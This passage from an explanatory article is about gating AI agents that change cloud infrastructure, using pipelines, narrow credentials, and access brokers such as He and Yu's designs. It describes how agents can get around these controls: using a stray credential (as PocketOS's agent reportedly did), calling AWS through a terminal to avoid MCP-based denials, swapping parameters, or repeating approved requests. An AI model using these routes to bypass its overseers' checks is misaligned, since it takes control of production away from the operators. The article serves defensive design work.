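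| A real check | A person or program that the agent can't skip examines the change first and can refuse it | The port stays closed, but a rule for one trusted address could pass |

In the first row, the provider still checks the credential, but the check is certain to pass. PocketOS was in this position unless Cursor asked someone for approval.

Most agents with a carefully limited role on AWS fall into the second row. A role that covers only staging keeps the agent out of production entirely, which would prevent some of the worst accidents. But the agent could still open the staging database, where some companies keep copies of real customer data, to the internet.

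An organisation can reach the third row in several ways. On Azure, a deny rule can examine the requested firewall settings. On AWS, a CloudFormation hook can examine them if an SCP blocks every other way of making the change. The organisation can also put an access broker between the agent and the API, or give the agent read-only credentials and let it propose changes in code that go through the pipeline. Mandatory approval by a person also counts if the approver can see what the change will affect.

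The same agent may face a check on one change but not on another. For example, an Azure rule that keeps a database's port closed won't stop an agent with the database password from emptying the tables. If an agent can read several credentials, it is only as restricted as the least restricted one, because it needs only one that works.

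## Can an AI agent be made to pass through a gate?

An organisation can make an AI agent pass through a gate by removing every credential that would let it bypass the gate. The agent can then propose changes in code for the pipeline to make, or send its requests to an access broker, a service that holds the credentials and makes a change only after checking it. A weaker option is to give the agent narrow, short-lived credentials. With any of these, the agent can still avoid the gate if it finds another working credential, as PocketOS's agent did.

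| | Proposals to the pipeline | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Minutes to days | Under a second | About 0.14 seconds in one test on AWS, plus any human approval |
| Changes covered | Those described in code | Those made with that credential | Those the broker supports |
| Can it refuse only the dangerous firewall rule? | Yes | Not on AWS | Yes, if it checks the port and addresses |
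| Main remaining gap | Urgent repairs and work outside the code | Harmful changes within the permissions | Bad approvals and broker outages |

### An agent that can only propose code

In this arrangement, the agent can read the live infrastructure and open pull requests, but it can't change anything at the provider. To open port 5432, it edits the Terraform code and submits a pull request, which goes through the same policy gate and review as an engineer's.

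Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend putting code that agents write to connect systems through the same reviewed release process as other production code. They work mostly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago that uses agents to help run its instruments.

Instructions alone don't force an AI agent through a gate. AWS offers a file of standing instructions for agents to prefer infrastructure as code to direct commands, but an agent with write credentials can ignore them.

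Removing the write credentials still leaves some gaps:

- **Control of the gate.** The agent must not be able to approve its own pull requests or change the policy rules without review.
- **Code that runs during the plan.** Terraform code can start other programs while Terraform computes a plan. A pipeline that plans an agent's code before anyone has read it should therefore use read-only credentials for that step.
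- **Secrets.** State files can contain passwords, so an agent that can read them may find a credential that allows changes.
- **Delay.** Many teams in the DORA survey took more than a week to get a change into production. A team can merge low-risk proposals automatically to save time, but then the policy gate is the only check.

Some work, such as restarting a server or restoring a backup, also involves no change to the code, so an agent that does it needs another arrangement.

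### An agent with narrow, short-lived credentials

The organisation can instead give the agent a temporary credential for one task. AWS recommends limiting an agent's role to the permissions its task requires. This adds almost no delay, and AWS enforces the limits whichever tool the agent uses.

Permissions can't limit an agent to exactly what its task requires. AWS permissions can't specify a port or address range, so an agent that needs to open port 443 to an internal network could use the same credential to open port 5432 to the internet.

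A short credential lifetime mainly helps against theft. AWS's temporary role credentials last at least 15 minutes, long enough for a script as fast as Atlassian's to delete about 570 sites. Restricting the credential to one resource would prevent far more damage than shortening its lifetime. If the agent can renew its credential without a new check, the expiry hardly restricts it.

### How an access broker handles a change

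The most detailed published designs for such a broker come from Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, published in April, describe the following steps:

1. **Stated intent.** The agent submits a structured proposal that describes the result it wants, instead of calling AWS.
2. **Evaluation against live state.** The broker looks up the current infrastructure, including what depends on the resource and how much traffic it carries. It then applies written rules and approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person.
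3. **Bounded contract.** If the broker approves, it writes a contract that names the permitted action, the resource and a time limit.
4. **Temporary credential.** The broker obtains a short-lived AWS credential that covers only that action and resource.
5. **Record.** The broker stores the intent, the information it used, its decision and the outcome together. An investigator can then see why a change happened, which CloudTrail doesn't record.

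The second step can catch mistakes that a pipeline gate would miss. In one of He and Yu's simulations, an agent proposed deleting a server it had identified as unused. Live data showed that other systems depended on the server, so the broker blocked the deletion.

An example rule in the paper stops an agent with a low trust score from changing a setting that a person has edited within the past hour. This could keep the agent from undoing an emergency repair that it mistakes for drift.

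If two proposals conflict, the broker compares their priorities:

priority = α × authority + β × trust

Authority depends on the proposer's role, and trust is a score from 0 to 1 for past reliability. The organisation chooses the weights α and β. The broker also rejects proposals that are too old and refers ties to a person.

The April contract has the same weakness as an ordinary narrow credential, because it doesn't include the port or address range. The agent could state a harmless intent, receive the credential and then add a different rule to the same group.

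### Certificates and a second check

He and Yu published two further designs in June. One decides whether to approve a proposal, and the other makes the approved change.

For the approval, He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, score each proposal by its possible consequences:

score = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B stands for how much of the system the change could affect, P for the extra privileges it needs, D for the sensitivity of the data, I for how hard the change is to reverse, and U for uncertainty. The organisation sets the weights.

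The score and the organisation's policy determine which checks a change must pass. Restarting a server that stores no data needs only an automatic rule check, while an agent may never delete audit logs. A firewall change needs votes from several automated reviewers and signatures from people. In one example, a security reviewer vetoes a proposal to open port 22 to the internet.

An approved proposal receives a certificate, a digitally signed record of the exact change, the evidence behind it, the policy version and the expiry time. AWS doesn't accept the certificate as a credential, so the agent can't use it to change anything directly.

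He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe the service that makes the change. It proceeds only if every one of these conditions holds:

allowed = valid signature ∧ exact match ∧ not expired ∧ current policy ∧ not revoked ∧ no drift ∧ not used before ∧ enforceable

"Drift" here means the live resource has changed since the approval, whether or not it matches the infrastructure code. "Enforceable" means either the provider or the broker can keep the change within every approved limit. AWS can't restrict the port, so the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which compares the port and addresses with the certificate. The proxy uses the temporary AWS credential, and the agent has no standing credentials for production.

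The drift check can be too strict. With no tolerance for differences, the broker refused a change even if someone had edited only a tag or description. It rejected 4.2 per cent of requests this way in a simulated workload. The agent then has to apply again, and a firewall change may need new human signatures.

### Swapped parameters and repeated requests

In October, He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, turned to three ways in which an agent could misuse a valid approval:

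- **Swapped parameters.** An agent has permission to take a test server out of service but names a production database server in its request. The broker compares the whole request with the signed permission and refuses.
- **Simultaneous use.** Two tasks present the same permission at once. All copies of the broker share one record of used permissions, and only one request can claim each entry.
- **Lost responses.** The provider may have made a change even though its reply never arrived. The broker marks the outcome as unknown and treats the permission as used, so the agent can't simply try again.

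The June broker already compared parameters and refused certificates that had been used. KedgeFlow handles uncertain outcomes and replacement permissions more strictly. A replacement shares a single allowance with the original permission. This matters most when repeating a change adds to its effect. If an agent repeats a request for ten servers, for example, the company may end up with twenty.

The drawback is that a lost reply can delay a repair, because someone has to find out whether the first attempt worked before approving another.

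KedgeFlow doesn't coordinate separate approvals. Suppose a service has three servers and needs two of them. Two agents could each get permission to take a different server out of service, and the broker would accept both requests because each matches its own permission.

### What He and Yu prove and what they test

| Design | Guarantee under its assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenKedge* (April) | The state reconstructed from the broker's log contains only approved changes that don't conflict | Simulated conflicts and outages; 10,000 concurrent proposals gave the same result when repeated; peak of 3,200 changes a second |
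| *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (June) | An agent can't make a change without a certificate that meets the current policy | 500 proposals, each submitted five times, on one workstation with simulated cloud services |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* (June) | An agent can't change production without a valid, unused certificate for that exact change | 5,000 timed trials per configuration on live AWS and Kubernetes systems; 9,000 injected attacks and faults, all blocked |
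| *KedgeFlow* (October) | At most one attempt can claim each allowance, and every request sent matches its permission | 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances, with exactly 82 successes; 12 attack and misuse scenarios against a simulated target on one computer |

All four papers are by He and Yu, so they are successive versions of one idea rather than independent evidence. None reports use in production.

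The proofs depend on demanding assumptions. For the June broker, He and Yu assume that the agent has no other production credentials, that the provider rejects changes from anyone but the broker, and that the broker itself is secure. The conclusion follows fairly directly from these assumptions, but an organisation may find them hard to meet. The April guarantee covers only the broker's own log. If someone edited the firewall in the console, the log could miss the change, and the state reconstructed from it would then be wrong.

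The speed measurements are encouraging. On AWS, the June broker added 136.9 milliseconds to a typical firewall change that would otherwise take 85. The paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds, which doesn't match its tables, but even that delay is negligible if a person also has to approve the change. The April paper reports an average of 11 milliseconds for a policy check alone.

Approval is less reliable than execution. In the test of *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, 0.4 per cent of admissions were unsafe, and 68.2 per cent fewer actions needed human approval than under full human review. If the 0.4 per cent applied to all proposals, a company with 1,000 similar proposals a day would let through about four unsafe changes daily. In one KedgeFlow scenario, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful change, and the broker carried it out correctly.

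The nine scenarios in the June attack tests also leave out the most important attack, in which an agent calls AWS directly with its own credentials, even though He and Yu list it as their first threat. For KedgeFlow, they tried three direct connections to the simulated target, and all three failed. That is weak evidence about a real company, where an agent might find many other routes.

Google's safe proxies show that a similar arrangement can work in production for people. The Advanced Photon Source uses a simpler gate for agents. Du and colleagues describe a server that passes an agent's commands to the queue that runs experiments, and the queue won't move equipment during a measurement. But it can't detect a command from another program or an operator moving a motor by hand. It also doesn't request approval, so the agent software has to.

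### Can the agent obtain another working credential?

A broker doesn't limit what an agent can do with other credentials it finds, so it controls production only if none of them allows a production change. An agent that finds one forgotten administrator key could change production despite the certificates, signatures and drift checks.

An organisation can try to find and remove every such key, but it is safer to also make the keys useless. The June design uses service control policies (SCPs) that deny high-risk changes to everyone except the broker. An agent that found an engineer's old key could then no longer use it to open port 5432. But if the company also exempts its pipeline so that it can change firewalls, an agent with a copy of the pipeline's key can bypass the broker. SCPs also don't apply to the management account.

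An agent can also gain a credential through an approved change. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a request for a new cloud server, which may come with a role that can only read data for the task or one with much broader permissions. If the broker checks only the request and the price, it can't determine which role the agent will get.

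Zhu and Wang propose holding each new resource in quarantine until the broker has checked what it can do. Their reference model accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with Docker, a tool for running isolated programs, the two harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start. But their proofs also depend on every new resource and protected action passing through the broker. AWS already offers a partial safeguard, because launching a server and attaching a role to it require separate permissions.

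A team can test its own setup with AWS's dry-run option, which checks whether a caller has permission to add a firewall rule without adding one. The team would collect every credential that the agent can read and use each one for a dry run against a production security group. AWS should deny permission each time. The team should repeat the test regularly, since new keys appear, and search the audit log for firewall changes by unexpected identities. The test doesn't cover keys on other machines that the agent can log in to.

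### How AWS marks requests from agents

AWS marks requests that agents send through its own servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but not requests that agents send through the ordinary command line. Through the main MCP server, an agent can call more than 15,000 AWS API operations.

According to AWS, these servers add two labels to requests. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request that comes through one of the servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server. Permission policies and SCPs can use both labels, so a company could, for example, let an engineer delete storage buckets but refuse the same deletion when it comes through an MCP server.

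AWS warns that these distinctions don't apply when an agent calls AWS APIs through a command shell instead. If AWS refused a deletion requested through the MCP server, the agent could run the equivalent command in a terminal with the same credentials, and AWS would allow it.

A company can close this gap by giving agents their own role and denying that role any change that doesn't come through the MCP server. Direct requests should then fail because they don't carry the server's name. AWS publishes a similar example for its Kubernetes service. However, the MCP server doesn't apply the company's firewall policy, so the agent could still open port 5432 through the server if its role allows firewall changes.

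The separate role also identifies agents more reliably than the MCP labels. AWS checks the caller's identity on every signed request, so a rule about the agents' role also applies when the agent uses the command line. The rule fails only if the agent uses someone else's credential.

Companies should also check their older rules. AWS used to let them block its MCP server by denying certain `aws-mcp` actions. AWS says those rules no longer have any effect and that companies need to rewrite them with the new labels.

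### Port 5432 through the broker

Suppose a company uses He and Yu's June designs, and its agent wants to let a reporting tool reach the PostgreSQL database.

1. The agent proposes opening port 5432 to every address. The company's policy forbids this, so the approval service rejects the proposal and AWS never receives a request.
2. The agent proposes access from the reporting tool's address alone. The automated reviewers agree, and the required people sign after seeing the port, the address and the evidence.
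3. The approval service issues a certificate for that exact rule.
4. The broker checks the certificate and the live firewall. If a colleague has changed the firewall in the meantime, the broker may refuse and require a new approval.
5. The broker obtains a 15-minute credential. Its proxy confirms the port and address, and AWS adds the rule.
6. The broker records the result.

The broker has checked the change, but someone still has to add the rule to the Terraform code, or a later pipeline run may remove it. Alternatively, the broker could handle only work such as restarts, and refuse changes to anything the code describes and direct the agent to the pipeline.

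### An emergency while the broker is down

Suppose a faulty merge deletes the rule that lets the company's main application reach the database, and the broker is down. The agent can't restore the rule because it has no credential of its own. A broker outage blocks all changes by agents, as He and Yu acknowledge, and they recommend running copies of the broker in several locations. If the agent still has read-only access, it can find the missing rule and write out the repair for an engineer.

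In He and Yu's emergency override, a person signs a request, but the broker has to verify the signature and carry out the change. The override may therefore work when another part of the system has failed, but not when the broker has. For that case, the company also needs a break-glass role that AWS accepts directly and that is exempt from the SCP that blocks everyone else.

This role is another working credential, so the agent must not be able to reach it. If the engineer activates it in a terminal on the computer where the agent runs, the agent may be able to use the same session. The engineer should make the repair from a separate machine and then add the rule to the code.

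When the broker returns, it should refuse earlier certificates for that firewall if the repair changed the settings their approvals relied on. Restoring the broker's database from a backup could also let an agent repeat a change, because an old copy may list used permissions as unused. He and Yu therefore require any recovery procedure to preserve the record of used permissions.
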